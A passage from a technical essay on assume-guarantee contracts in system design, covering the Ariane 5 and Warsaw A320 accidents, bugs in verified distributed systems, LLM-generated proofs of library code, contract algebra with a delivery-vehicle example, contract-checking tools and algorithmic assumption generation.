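- R, the requirement, describes what people want to be true in the world.
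- S, the specification, describes what the machine must do. It may mention only what the machine and the world share, such as sensor signals and commands.
- W, the domain knowledge, describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does.

The engineer then has to show that W and S together entail R. (Zave and Jackson wrote K for the domain knowledge. The letter W comes from a paper they published in 2000 with Carl and Elsa Gunter.)

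For the delivery vehicle, the three could read as follows.

- R: the vehicle does not collide with a stationary obstacle.
- S: the software never commands a speed above 10 m/s. Within 0.5 s of a detection signal it sends the full-brake command, and it holds that command until the wheel-speed reading is 0.
- W: the vehicle never exceeds the commanded speed. The sensor signals every stationary obstacle at 15 m or more. The full-brake command produces a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². The wheel-speed reading is 0 only when the vehicle is standing still.

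The entailment is the stopping-distance calculation from the first section. If S, W and R are sets of traces, it becomes S ∩ W ⊆ R, which has the same form as M ∩ A ⊆ G in the definition of a contract. So W is an assumption and R is a guarantee, and Jackson and Zave add rules about vocabulary.

That discipline has already exposed an assumption about wheel speed that the first version of the contract lacked. The assumption came to light only because S may not mention the vehicle's true speed, which the software cannot observe. If the wheels lock on ice, the wheel-speed reading drops to 0 while the vehicle is still sliding. S then allows the software to release the brakes, so a program could do so and still be proved to satisfy S.

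One of Jackson's examples is a real accident of this sort, involving a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in September 1993. The designers wanted reverse thrust to be available only while the aircraft was moving along the runway. In Jackson's simplified account, the software detected this movement from pulses sent by wheel sensors. This relied on two pieces of domain knowledge: the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. At Warsaw the tyres slid on a film of water without turning, so the software delayed reverse thrust, as its specification required. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

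Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents involving software, holds that almost all of them stem from unsafe requirements. The blogger egdaylight quotes her alongside Smith and Jackson, and the three agree on the main point, that formal verification can show only that two formal descriptions are consistent with each other.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to an assumption about horizontal velocity that had been true of Ariane 4.

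The inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement, was practically the same on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. Its software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be at most 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail, but protected only four of them to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

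The routine's contract would assume that the horizontal bias stays within 16 bits whenever the routine runs. Ariane 4's flights satisfied this assumption, but Ariane 5 violated it because its early trajectory has considerably higher horizontal velocities. In the terms of the first section, the component still implemented its contract, but its new environment was not valid.

The failed conversion raised a software exception, and the unit's specification required the processor to shut down after any such exception. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. In response, the main computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, and the boosters tore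 away.

The shutdown rule also assumed that any failure would be a random hardware failure. According to the Board, the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only such failures. Switching to a backup makes sense for them, but not for a software error, because two identical programs given the same input fail together.

The routine wasn't needed in flight. It aligned the unit before lift-off, and it kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently, but its engineers kept the routine so that the two rockets' software would have more in common.

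The Board found no justification in the source code for the unprotected variables, and described the assumption as "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's requirements. The Board wanted the specification of every mission-critical device to include a declaration of its operating limits, which it believed would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory.

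### Whether a written precondition would have saved the rocket

Bertrand Meyer had been promoting a way to record such limits since 1986. He called it design by contract and developed it with his programming language Eiffel. The programmer attaches Hoare's preconditions and postconditions to each routine in the program text. A third kind of condition, the class invariant, states what every routine of a class must preserve. The caller is responsible for the precondition and the routine for the postcondition. Programmers typically have these conditions checked automatically during testing and switch the checks off in the released version so that the program runs faster.

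Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer applied this to the accident in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997). They argued that the conversion routine should have had an explicit precondition limiting the horizontal bias. Reviewers of the reused software could then have checked that limit against the new rocket, and any test that exceeded it would have reported the violation. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash.

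In a published critique, the software engineer Ken Garlington replied that a precondition helps only if somebody checks it against the new trajectory, and that perhaps nobody would have. The people reading the code may not have had the trajectory data, and tests that did not use the trajectory would not have violated the precondition.

The Board's findings support Garlington on testing. Nobody ran the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, and the simulations of complete flights used software modules in place of the two real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. Such a test would have done so with or without a precondition. A check during the flight would not have helped, because the computer did detect the bad conversion, and the shutdown that followed led to the loss of the rocket.

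Jézéquel and Meyer have a better case on review, though it depends on where the limit is written. Most people reading the supplier's source code would not have had the trajectory figures. If the limit had been in the unit's specification, it would have reached the partners who had those figures and had decided not to pass them on, but someone would still have had to be given the job of comparing the limit with the figures.

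### Bugs in three verified systems

The Ariane software had no formal proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several computers exchange messages to keep shared data consistent. The researchers read the source code and documentation to find what each proof assumed, then tested those assumptions.

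They found 16 bugs. None lay in the distributed protocols that the developers had proved correct.

| Where the bug lay | Number | What the proof took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 | This code and the services beneath it behave as the model describes |
| Specification | 3 | The specification expresses what users need |
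| Verification tools | 2 | The tools report success only for a valid proof |

Some of the bugs crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to clients or lost data. In Verdi, for example, a crash while the system was saving its state could destroy the saved data. The proof assumed that a save either completed or didn't happen at all.

This fits Smith's picture, except that the false assumptions in these proofs were mostly about other software, which people can test easily. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code and can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs, so most of the false assumptions could have been found by testing for them. The absence of protocol bugs is also good evidence that the proofs worked, although review and testing could have missed some.

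### Proofs about compiled code in 2026

Proofs like these used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this with Theorem, a formal verification firm. The journalist Tom Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the libraries all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project.

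OSS-Fuzz provides fuzzing for open-source projects, running programs on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Claude converted the existing fuzz tests, which try only some inputs, into mathematical specifications that cover every input meeting their conditions. According to *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, Claude proved that 239 entry points, the places where a caller can start running a library's code, do not crash under the stated conditions. The report puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 in a typical proof. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq, the proof checker formerly named Coq, checks each one against its specification.

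The contract behind each proof looks roughly like this.

- Assumption: the processor executes RISC-V instructions as the machine model describes, Linux responds as a second model describes, the program runs as a single thread, and the input meets the specification's conditions.
- Guarantee: the entry point does not crash.

Proofs about compiled instructions, such as those in the RISC-V family, avoid two assumptions that proofs about source code usually need. The software researcher Alperen Keles explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that the prover no longer needs a model of the programming language or trust in the compiler, and that compilers have many bugs. The proofs still rely on models of the processor and of Linux, and Keles considers this trusted part still huge. Most of the bugs in the 2017 study were also in the connection to the operating system.

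Attempting the proofs exposed real errors, because a false statement can't be proved. One bug in an image decoder appears only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which may be why years of fuzzing had missed it. Another was in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Claude also repaired bugs it found and proved the repaired versions.

Anthropic acknowledges that verified software can still contain bugs, because each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof. The work so far covers single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs in a modelled Linux environment. The proofs do not directly apply to most phones and servers, which have Arm or x86 processors and run different compiled code. An image decoder could also be proved free of crashes and still always produce the wrong picture.

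### What cheaper proofs change

In 1985, Smith objected that proofs had been done only for programs of a few hundred lines. That objection is much weaker now, but his argument about models does not depend on program length.

Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. They have an interest in saying so, because they work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with these tasks. But an experiment in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) also suggests this. The paper concerns bugs that break a program's implicit rules without necessarily causing a crash. The researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs containing 21 known bugs. In some trials the model had to infer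 the broken rule from the source code, and in others the researchers supplied it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) lists the results.

| Method | Bugs found when the model inferred the rule | Bugs found when the researchers supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by the model | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

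The model found every bug when it was given the rule and tried to argue that the code obeyed it, but it missed 13 without the rule. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a rule chosen to match a known bug also hints at where the bug is. The arguments were also informal, and no proof checker had examined them. Still, knowing what the code was supposed to do seems to have been harder than checking whether it did so.

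Making proofs easier to produce mostly leaves existing errors in the assumptions rather than moving new ones there. A proof removes errors from the part it covers, so a larger share of the remaining errors lies in the specification and the assumptions, even if their number stays the same. The number could also grow, because people will produce far more specifications than before. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. He argues that readers used to trust that a verified system had a meaningful specification, because researchers had spent years on the work and staked their reputations on it. A specification generated in minutes gives no such assurance, and its assumption may be one that no real environment meets. Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

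The label "verified" already causes disputes. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* after reporting five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Cryspen responded with a long post on the technique's strengths and limits.

When proofs take little effort, engineers can also shorten the list of assumptions by proving another component correct instead of trusting it, as Anthropic did by verifying the compiler's output. They can also redo a proof when an assumption changes. If tests show that worn tyres reach only 4 m/s², the vehicle's designers can put in the new figure and see at once that 15 m of detection distance is no longer enough. Reviewers can spend their time on 239 specifications and two models instead of 180 million lines of proof.

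That leaves W, the assumptions about the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) still depends on them. It requires AI agents to prove that each action keeps an agreement, but people still have to vouch for the tools' descriptions of the world. Smith expected models to do best in "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance. They are clear for a library that decodes image files, but mostly not for a vehicle on a public road.

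If proofs had been easy to produce, an engineer proving that the conversion always succeeds would have had to write down a bound on the horizontal bias, because the proof is impossible without one. The bound was a reasonable assumption given Ariane 4's figures. But the proof checker would have accepted the same proof for Ariane 5, and a person with the new trajectory would have had to notice that the bound no longer held.

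## Combining and refining contracts in system design, from 2001

The company that assembles a car or a rocket seldom designs all its parts. In their 2007 paper, Benveniste and colleagues write that car and aircraft makers once did most of the design in-house but began buying entire subsystems from suppliers in the 1980s. Makers then found errors only when they put the subsystems together, and correcting them so late caused delays and extra cost. From 2001, researchers developed ways to calculate from contracts alone whether parts will work together, before anyone builds them.

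### Interface automata

Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced interface automata in 2001. An interface automaton is a diagram of states and transitions that records the order in which a component accepts inputs and sends outputs. If a state has no transition for some input, the component assumes that its environment never sends that input in that state.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has a brake tester that receives the signal "grip" or "slip" from the road. The tester sends "pass" to the route planner after "grip" and "fail" after "slip". The planner accepts "pass" but has no transition for "fail", so the pair is in an error state once the tester is about to send "fail".

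De Alfaro and Henzinger consider two components compatible if some environment can make them work together. The tester and the planner are compatible by this definition because they work together on a road that never sends "slip". This approach is more optimistic than one that could call them incompatible because they can reach an error state. Mouelhi, Chouali and Mountassir also call it the "environment-constraining" view.

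A program can decide compatibility by combining the two automata and deleting every state from which outputs and internal steps alone can lead to an error, since no environment can prevent those steps. If the starting state remains, the components are compatible, and the remaining automaton is the interface of the pair. In the example, this interface still accepts "grip" but no longer accepts "slip", so the program has derived an assumption about the road that neither designer wrote down. If a loose cable could make the tester send "fail" at any time, the program would delete the starting state too, and the components would be incompatible.

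Compatibility shows only that the components could work in some environment, and an environment that never sends anything is often enough. The integrator, the company that puts the parts together, still has to compare the calculated assumption with the actual road.

An interface can leave out most of what a component does. Henzinger's *What is an Interface?* gives the example of a component that computes z = x/y. Its interface records only that x and y are natural numbers, y is not 0, and z is a real number. Someone connecting the component to others has to know that y must not be 0, but not how the component divides.

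### The algebra of contracts

Interface automata describe sequences of separate events. The contracts of Benveniste and colleagues are sets of traces, which can also describe quantities that change continuously, such as speed. According to *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020), Negulescu had already worked out the same algebra for concurrent programs, under the name "process spaces".

The formulas below are for saturated contracts, in which G already includes every trace outside A. Each contract Cᵢ is a pair (Aᵢ, Gᵢ).

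| Name | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, C₁ ≤ C₂ | A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ⊆ G₂ | Replace a part with contract C₂ by one with contract C₁ |
| Conjunction, C₁ ∧ C₂ | (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂) | Require one part to meet each of two contracts |
| Merging, C₁ • C₂ | (A₁ ∩ A₂, (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂)) | Require both guarantees of one part, but only when both assumptions hold |
| Composition, C₁ ∥ C₂ | ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂) | Describe two parts working together |
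| Quotient, C / C₁ | (A ∩ G₁, (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)) | Find what a missing part must do, given a target C and an existing part |

#### Refinement

The vehicle's controller reacts in 0.5 s and needs to detect an obstacle at 15 m. Suppose another supplier offers a controller that reacts in 0.2 s, so the vehicle stops within 2 + 10 = 12 m. Its contract assumes detection at only 12 m and still guarantees no collision, so it refines the old one. Every environment valid for the old contract is also valid for the new one, and every implementation of the new contract implements the old one. The integrator can therefore swap the controllers without rechecking the rest of the vehicle, but could not do so with a controller that needs 18 m.

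#### Conjunction and merging

Conjunction combines separate requirements on one component. Suppose one contract requires the vehicle to stop within 15 m of detection if braking reaches 5 m/s², and another requires it to stop within 25 m if braking reaches 2.5 m/s². Their conjunction assumes only that braking reaches 2.5 m/s², because the vehicle must meet the second contract even when the first one's assumption fails. It guarantees a stop within 25 m under that assumption, and within 15 m whenever braking reaches 5 m/s².

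The 2007 paper gives an example with a control unit and a monitoring unit. The contract for normal operation assumes that the control unit has not failed, and the contract for emergencies assumes that the monitoring unit has not failed. The conjunction of the two contracts assumes that at least one of the units has not failed. Benveniste and colleagues didn't print the conjunction's guarantee in full because the formula was "hardly understandable to the user".

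A merged contract requires less of the component than a conjunction does. Suppose one team's contract is about stopping and assumes braking of 5 m/s², while another team's guarantees a reaction within 0.5 s and assumes that route planning uses at most half the processor. If a wet road prevents that much braking but route planning stays within its limit, the conjunction still requires the 0.5 s reaction, while the merged contract requires nothing. *Pacti* recommends merging for viewpoints that must hold at the same time and conjunction for those that need not.

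#### Composition

Incer and colleagues define composition by three requirements, and they credit the principle to Abadi and Lamport.

- Any implementation of C₁ and any implementation of C₂ together implement the composite contract.
- An implementation of C₁, together with a valid environment E of the composite, is a valid environment for C₂.
- An implementation of C₂, together with E, is a valid environment for C₁.

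The composite is the most refined contract that meets all three. The largest implementation of a saturated contract C₁ is G₁, so the second requirement becomes E ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂, or equivalently E ⊆ A₂ ∪ ¬G₁. Similarly, the third becomes E ⊆ A₁ ∪ ¬G₂. The weakest assumption that satisfies both is (A₂ ∪ ¬G₁) ∩ (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂). Saturation means that ¬G₁ ⊆ A₁ and ¬G₂ ⊆ A₂, so this simplifies to (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

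The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) in the assumption lets one component's guarantee discharge the other's assumption. It admits every trace in which a component breaks its guarantee, but such traces never occur when both suppliers have implemented their components correctly.

Suppliers can work separately because composition preserves refinement. If the integrator checks that C₁ ∥ C₂ refines the system's contract, each supplier can build to its own contract, or to any refinement of it, and the finished parts together will meet the system's contract.

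### Composing a perception unit with a controller

A perception unit detects stationary obstacles at 20 m or more if there is enough light, say 50 lux. The light level is ℓ, the detection distance is d, and the deceleration that braking reaches is b. The two contracts are as follows.

- Perception unit: assume ℓ ≥ 50, and guarantee d ≥ 20.
- Controller: assume d ≥ 15 and b ≥ 5, and guarantee no collision.

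Saturation turns the guarantees into "d ≥ 20 or ℓ < 50" and "no collision, or d < 15, or b < 5". The composition formula then gives an assumption that still contains d. But one component passes d to the other inside the vehicle, and nobody outside can set it, so the composite contract should include only light, braking and collisions.

Benveniste and colleagues eliminate such a variable, d, by requiring the assumption to hold for every value of d (∀d A) and the guarantee to hold for at least one (∃d G). The assumption must hold for every value because the environment does not control d. Dividing the values of d into three ranges simplifies the assumption.

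| Value of d | What the composite assumption requires |
|---|---|
| Below 15 | ℓ ≥ 50 |
| From 15 to below 20 | ℓ ≥ 50, or both b ≥ 5 and a collision |
| 20 or more | b ≥ 5, and either ℓ ≥ 50 or a collision |

The first row has no braking condition because a detection distance below 15 m in good light means the perception unit has broken its guarantee, and the environment is not responsible for that. In the other two rows, a collision means the controller has broken its guarantee. An environment satisfies all three rows exactly when ℓ ≥ 50 and b ≥ 5, so the composite assumption is "at least 50 lux, and braking of at least 5 m/s²".

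The composite's guarantee is derived similarly. If the light or the braking is insufficient, some value of d satisfies both guarantees even when there is a collision, so the composite guarantees nothing. If both are sufficient, d must be at least 20, and the controller's guarantee then rules out a collision.

If the perception unit guaranteed only 12 m, a value such as d = 13 would satisfy its guarantee but violate the controller's assumption, and no light level or road surface could prevent this. The composite assumption would therefore be empty, so the integrator would learn that the two parts are incompatible before buying either.

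Composition has to come before eliminating d, while d still connects the contracts. Eliminating d from each contract first would leave the perception unit with no guarantee and the controller with no valid environment.

Composition can also reject parts that work together. The formula doesn't account for the order of events, so it rejects two vehicles in a narrow aisle when each contract requires only that its vehicle stay in its half throughout if the other does. If both cross the middle, the trace satisfies both saturated guarantees but neither assumption. The induction over time that justified circular reasoning requires contracts that specify who may cross first.

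The calculation also can't produce an assumption about something that neither contract mentions, such as fog.

### Finding what a missing sensor must guarantee

The integrator might instead start with the controller and ask what kind of sensor to buy. The target contract C for the whole vehicle assumes ℓ ≥ 50 and b ≥ 5 and guarantees no collision. The quotient of C by the controller's contract is the least demanding contract a sensor can meet so that the sensor and controller together satisfy C.

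By the formula, the missing part may assume A ∩ G₁, which means that light and braking are sufficient and the controller keeps its contract. Under that assumption, it must ensure G ∩ A₁, which means no collision, d ≥ 15 and b ≥ 5. The assumption already includes b ≥ 5, and the controller's guarantee rules out a collision once d ≥ 15, so the sensor only has to provide d ≥ 15.

A sensor has no influence over braking or collisions, so its contract should leave out the variables that describe them. The sensor must meet its contract for every value those variables could take, so the contract reduces to assuming ℓ ≥ 50 and guaranteeing d ≥ 15. The perception unit with a range of 20 m refines this contract, but the integrator could also use a cheaper sensor with a range of 15 m.

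*Pacti* applies the quotient to a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. The car must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1x), where x is the distance, between 1 and 10. If the perception system recognises a fraction p of pedestrians, and p is at least 0.6, the controller achieves a probability of at least 1.58p − 0.622. For the controller to meet the target, the perception system must satisfy p ≥ 1.02 − 0.063x. At x = 1, it must recognise about 96% of pedestrians. From about x = 6.7 onwards, the controller's minimum of 60% is the stricter requirement.

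A perception team can compare such a figure with its results on a test set. But the controller's formula holds only for the range of recognition rates the researchers sampled. Passing the test also supports the contract only if the test images resemble images from the street.

### Two meanings of an assumption

In this literature, an assumption can be a condition or an obligation. If "braking reaches 5 m/s²" is a condition, the component's guarantee applies only when braking is at least that strong. If it is an obligation, nobody may use the component where braking is weaker, and the guarantee is also limited in the same way. Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta write in *OCRA* that most work on assume-guarantee reasoning treats assumptions as conditions, which contract-based design calls "weak" assumptions. Their tool, OCRA, treats them as obligations.

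Two contracts for the vehicle's controller show the difference.

- Contract P assumes b ≥ 5. It guarantees that there is no collision if d ≥ 15.
- Contract Q assumes b ≥ 5 and d ≥ 15. It guarantees that there is no collision.

Exactly the same programs implement P and Q. Suppose the integrator installs a sensor with a range of 12 m, and the vehicle hits an obstacle on a dry road. Under P, nobody has broken the contract, because the integrator provided the required braking and P requires nothing of the controller when d = 12. Under Q, the integrator is responsible for the collision, because the contract forbids using the controller in that environment.

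OCRA therefore checks two things when an engineer divides a system into parts. The system must meet its contract if all the parts meet theirs, and each part's assumption must follow from the system's assumption and the other parts' contracts. The first check would be enough if assumptions were only conditions. The perception unit and the controller pass the second check because the system's assumption includes enough light, which together with the perception unit's contract gives d ≥ 20.

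Cimatti and Tonetta, in *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design*, found a case where the two checks disagree. The system is a wheel brake that must respond to the pedal within 10 time units, assuming that its two pedal signals agree and at most one fault occurs. It has a main control unit, a backup, and a switch that passes on the main unit's command as long as that unit reports that its output is valid.

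An earlier version of the switch's contract, by Werner Damm and colleagues, assumed that the main unit's output is always valid and guaranteed a delay of at most 0.25 time units. Cimatti and Tonetta's version assumed nothing and guaranteed the same limit if the main unit's output is always valid. The same switches implement both contracts. But the earlier version fails the second check, because no other part ensures that the main unit's output stays valid, and the switch is meant for when it doesn't. Cimatti and Tonetta's prototype found a counterexample almost at once.

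The example suggests that a condition that may come and go in normal use, such as the main unit working, belongs inside the guarantee after an "if", while a condition that some person or company can and should ensure belongs in the assumption. The delivery company can reasonably accept the braking assumption as an obligation because it can keep its vehicles in the depot when it rains.

### Tools that check contracts and tools that compute them

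OCRA, a 2013 tool written in about 9,000 lines of C, checks contracts that can combine discrete events with continuously changing quantities. No algorithm can settle every question about such contracts, so in general OCRA searches for counterexamples up to a limited length. For the wheel brake, Cimatti and Tonetta's prototype searched up to length 10 in a few seconds and found none, though longer ones could exist. For contracts with only discrete events and yes/no variables, OCRA can also prove that no counterexample of any length exists.

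Cimatti and colleagues report that OCRA handles systems that engineers have divided many times well, because it checks each division separately. An industrial partner tried it on a satellite's guidance, navigation and control system and was pleased with OCRA's expressiveness and the time its checks took.

AGREE, published in 2012, also verifies a system level by level against the contracts of its parts. According to Cimatti and colleagues, it treats assumptions as conditions.

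With both tools, the engineer has to write every contract, and the tool checks whether they fit together. Pacti instead computes the missing contracts. The exact formulas for composition and quotient produce long results full of complements, so Pacti returns a simpler, conservative contract. A composite's contract may assume somewhat more than necessary, and a missing part's contract may be somewhat stricter than necessary. The resulting assumptions involve only inputs, and the guarantees involve only inputs and outputs.

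The 2023 version handles lists of linear inequalities, such as d ≥ 15. Its developers used it for examples in autonomous driving, synthetic biology and circuit design, and to plan collision-free paths for five robots on a grid. It does not compose two components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs, which rules out the kind of circular argument that Abadi, Lamport and McMillan had shown how to make sound.

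Those inequalities also cannot describe behavior over time. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended Pacti to GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that programs can also use to construct controllers. A GR(1) contract can state what holds at the start, what always holds and what happens again and again. To their knowledge, nobody had previously computed composites or missing-component contracts over interface variables for temporal formulas.

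The main example is an emergency-braking system. A supervisor chooses a speed command u from the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows the command to within 0.5 m/s. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 m/s. When there is no warning, the supervisor may choose any u between a tenth and a fifth of the distance in metres. If the obstacle is 18 m away, the supervisor could choose 1.8 m/s, which violates the vehicle's assumption.

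Pacti found the conflict by computing the composite, which assumes that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever there is no warning. Neither component's contract contains this condition. The supervisor's contract assumes that there is no warning beyond 15 m. Together, the two conditions exclude every distance between 15 and 20 m. A vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 3 m/s and measures the distance once a second can't avoid that range. An engineer who saw this would probably change one of the components, for example by raising the warning distance to 20 m.

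The quotient for a missing supervisor required the command u to be at most the obstacle distance minus 1.5, where 1 m is a safety margin and the other 0.5 allows for the 0.5 m/s error in following the command. The example also has a third component, which predicts the remaining clearance. Computing the quotient and the composite of all three components took 0.93 s.

Running time can grow steeply with the number of variables to eliminate. In tests with yes/no variables, the procedure that computes assumptions for composites took 0.06 s for two variables and 27 s for six, and it did not finish within 600 s for eight. With real-valued variables, it took less than 0.8 s for up to eight.

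Narter and colleagues proved that their results are always safe to use, and an exhaustive comparison on thousands of small random problems found no errors. But the procedure gave the exact answer on only 35.3% of the nontrivial problems. In the rest, the computed assumption is stricter than necessary, so an integrator who relies on it may reject an acceptable environment.

### Safety elements out of context

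Much of the car industry manages assumptions with documents instead of formulas. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines a "safety element out of context" as a safety-related part that its maker develops without a particular vehicle in mind. A typical example is a microcontroller that a chip maker sells to many suppliers.

The chip maker doesn't know which accidents a failure of the chip could cause. Westman and Nyberg point out that the standard requires engineers to define hazards by "conditions or behaviour that can be observed at the vehicle level". A contract about such a hazard has to mention things beyond the part's own inputs and outputs, as "no collision" does.

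The chip maker therefore assumes a set of safety requirements and a design for the rest of the system. A maker that hopes to sell a chip for use in brakes might assume that the strictest of the standard's four safety levels applies and that a separate circuit will monitor the supply voltage. It develops the chip under these assumptions and lists them in a safety manual. The company that builds the chip into a vehicle has to confirm that each assumption holds for that vehicle. If one doesn't, the company has to change the vehicle, get the chip changed, or show that the difference does no harm.

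These assumptions are obligations in OCRA's sense. They meet much of what Ariane's investigators asked for, because the limits are written down and a named company has to compare them with the new use. But an engineer makes that comparison by reading a manual, which covers only the uses the chip maker foresaw.

Suppose the manual requires a self-test every time the vehicle starts, because the maker expected drivers to switch off their cars every night. A delivery vehicle that runs around the clock for three weeks would meet this requirement with a single test, but the maker's failure calculation would have relied on about twenty.

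## Computing assumptions by algorithm, and controllers that break them, from 2002

The chip maker's engineers had to think of every assumption in their safety manual themselves. In 2002, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester showed that a program can compute an assumption from a model of the component and the property the component must satisfy. Another technique, called synthesis, constructs a component from an assumption and a guarantee, but the component may meet its contract by making the assumption false.

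### The weakest assumption

An assumption that is too strong rules out environments in which the component would work. One that is too weak admits environments in which the component fails. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, compute the assumption that makes neither mistake, known as the weakest assumption. For a component M and a property P, it is the assumption A for which the following holds for every environment E:

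- E satisfies A if and only if E and M together satisfy P.

In terms of traces, E ∩ M ⊆ P is equivalent to E ⊆ P ∪ ¬M, so the weakest assumption is P ∪ ¬M. The program must also express this set using only actions the environment can observe, because nobody could choose an environment by a condition on the component's internal steps.

In the 2002 example, a program called the writer updates a shared variable, which has a lock that only one program can hold at a time. The writer acquires the lock, updates the variable and releases the lock. The environment is another program that may do the same, and the property is that the two never update the variable at once. An ordinary model checker would report a violation because some environments ignore the lock, whereas the 2002 method computes an assumption about the environment.

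1. Combine the model of the component with an automaton that enters an error state as soon as the property fails, and hide the component's internal steps.
2. Treat every state from which internal steps alone can lead to the error state as an error too. Suppose the environment starts its update without the lock while the writer is idle. The writer can still acquire the lock and start its own update, and the environment can't prevent this, so that state counts as an error. If the starting state turns out to be an error, the property fails in every environment.
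3. Make the automaton deterministic, so that each sequence of environment actions leads to one state. A sequence that might lead to the error state counts as an error. Then delete the error state.

This leaves the assumption that the environment updates the variable only while it holds the lock. Step 2 works much like the compatibility test for interface automata, which also deletes states that no environment can make safe.

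Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried the method on the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover. One program, the Executive, carries out plans, and another checks the conditions the plans depend on. After the Executive reads a certain shared variable, the checker should not read it until the Executive has cleared it. A developer suspected that the code could violate this property but couldn't produce a run in which it did. The checker, its locks and the property together had 524 states, and the computed assumption had 7. The assumption required the Executive to acquire a lock before reading the variable and to hold the lock until it cleared the variable. The Executive's design satisfied this assumption.

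For another property of the rover, the researchers expected the assumption that the lock must protect every access, but the program found a weaker one that also depended on which values could occur while the environment held the lock. A weakest assumption can also be useless in practice. If it requires the environment to hold a lock forever, the component is safe only because it can never do anything. Giannakopoulou and colleagues see this as a sign that something is wrong with the component.

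Step 3 takes exponential time in the worst case. If the program runs out of memory before it finishes, the engineer gets no assumption.

### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, replaced the single calculation with a series of guesses. Let M₁ be the component that needs an assumption and M₂ the rest of the system. By Pnueli's rule, the system satisfies P if some assumption A passes two checks:

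- Component check: M₁ satisfies P in every environment that satisfies A.
- Environment check: M₂ satisfies A.

To find A, they use L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown set of sequences from the answers to queries about it. Here the unknown set is the weakest assumption, and a model checker supplies the answers.

1. L* submits short sequences of environment actions. These are called membership queries. For each one, the model checker runs M₁ on the sequence and reports whether P can fail. L* records the answers in a table and eventually builds the smallest automaton that agrees with all of them. This automaton is the candidate A.
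2. The model checker performs the component check. If it fails, A is too weak, and the counterexample contains a sequence that the next candidate must exclude.
3. If the component check succeeds, the model checker performs the environment check. If that succeeds too, P holds and the loop ends.
4. If the environment check fails, its counterexample is a sequence that M₂ can produce and A forbids. The model checker runs M₁ on it. If P fails, the system has a real fault, and the loop ends with a run that demonstrates it. If P holds, A was too strong, and the next candidate must allow the sequence.

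Step 4 keeps the method from raising false alarms, because an environment that breaks a badly guessed assumption has not necessarily done anything harmful.

The paper's small example is a communication channel. A part called Input accepts an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. A part called Output receives the item, outputs it and acknowledges it. The property requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input. Input is M₁, and the assumption may mention only the actions "send", "output" and "acknowledge".

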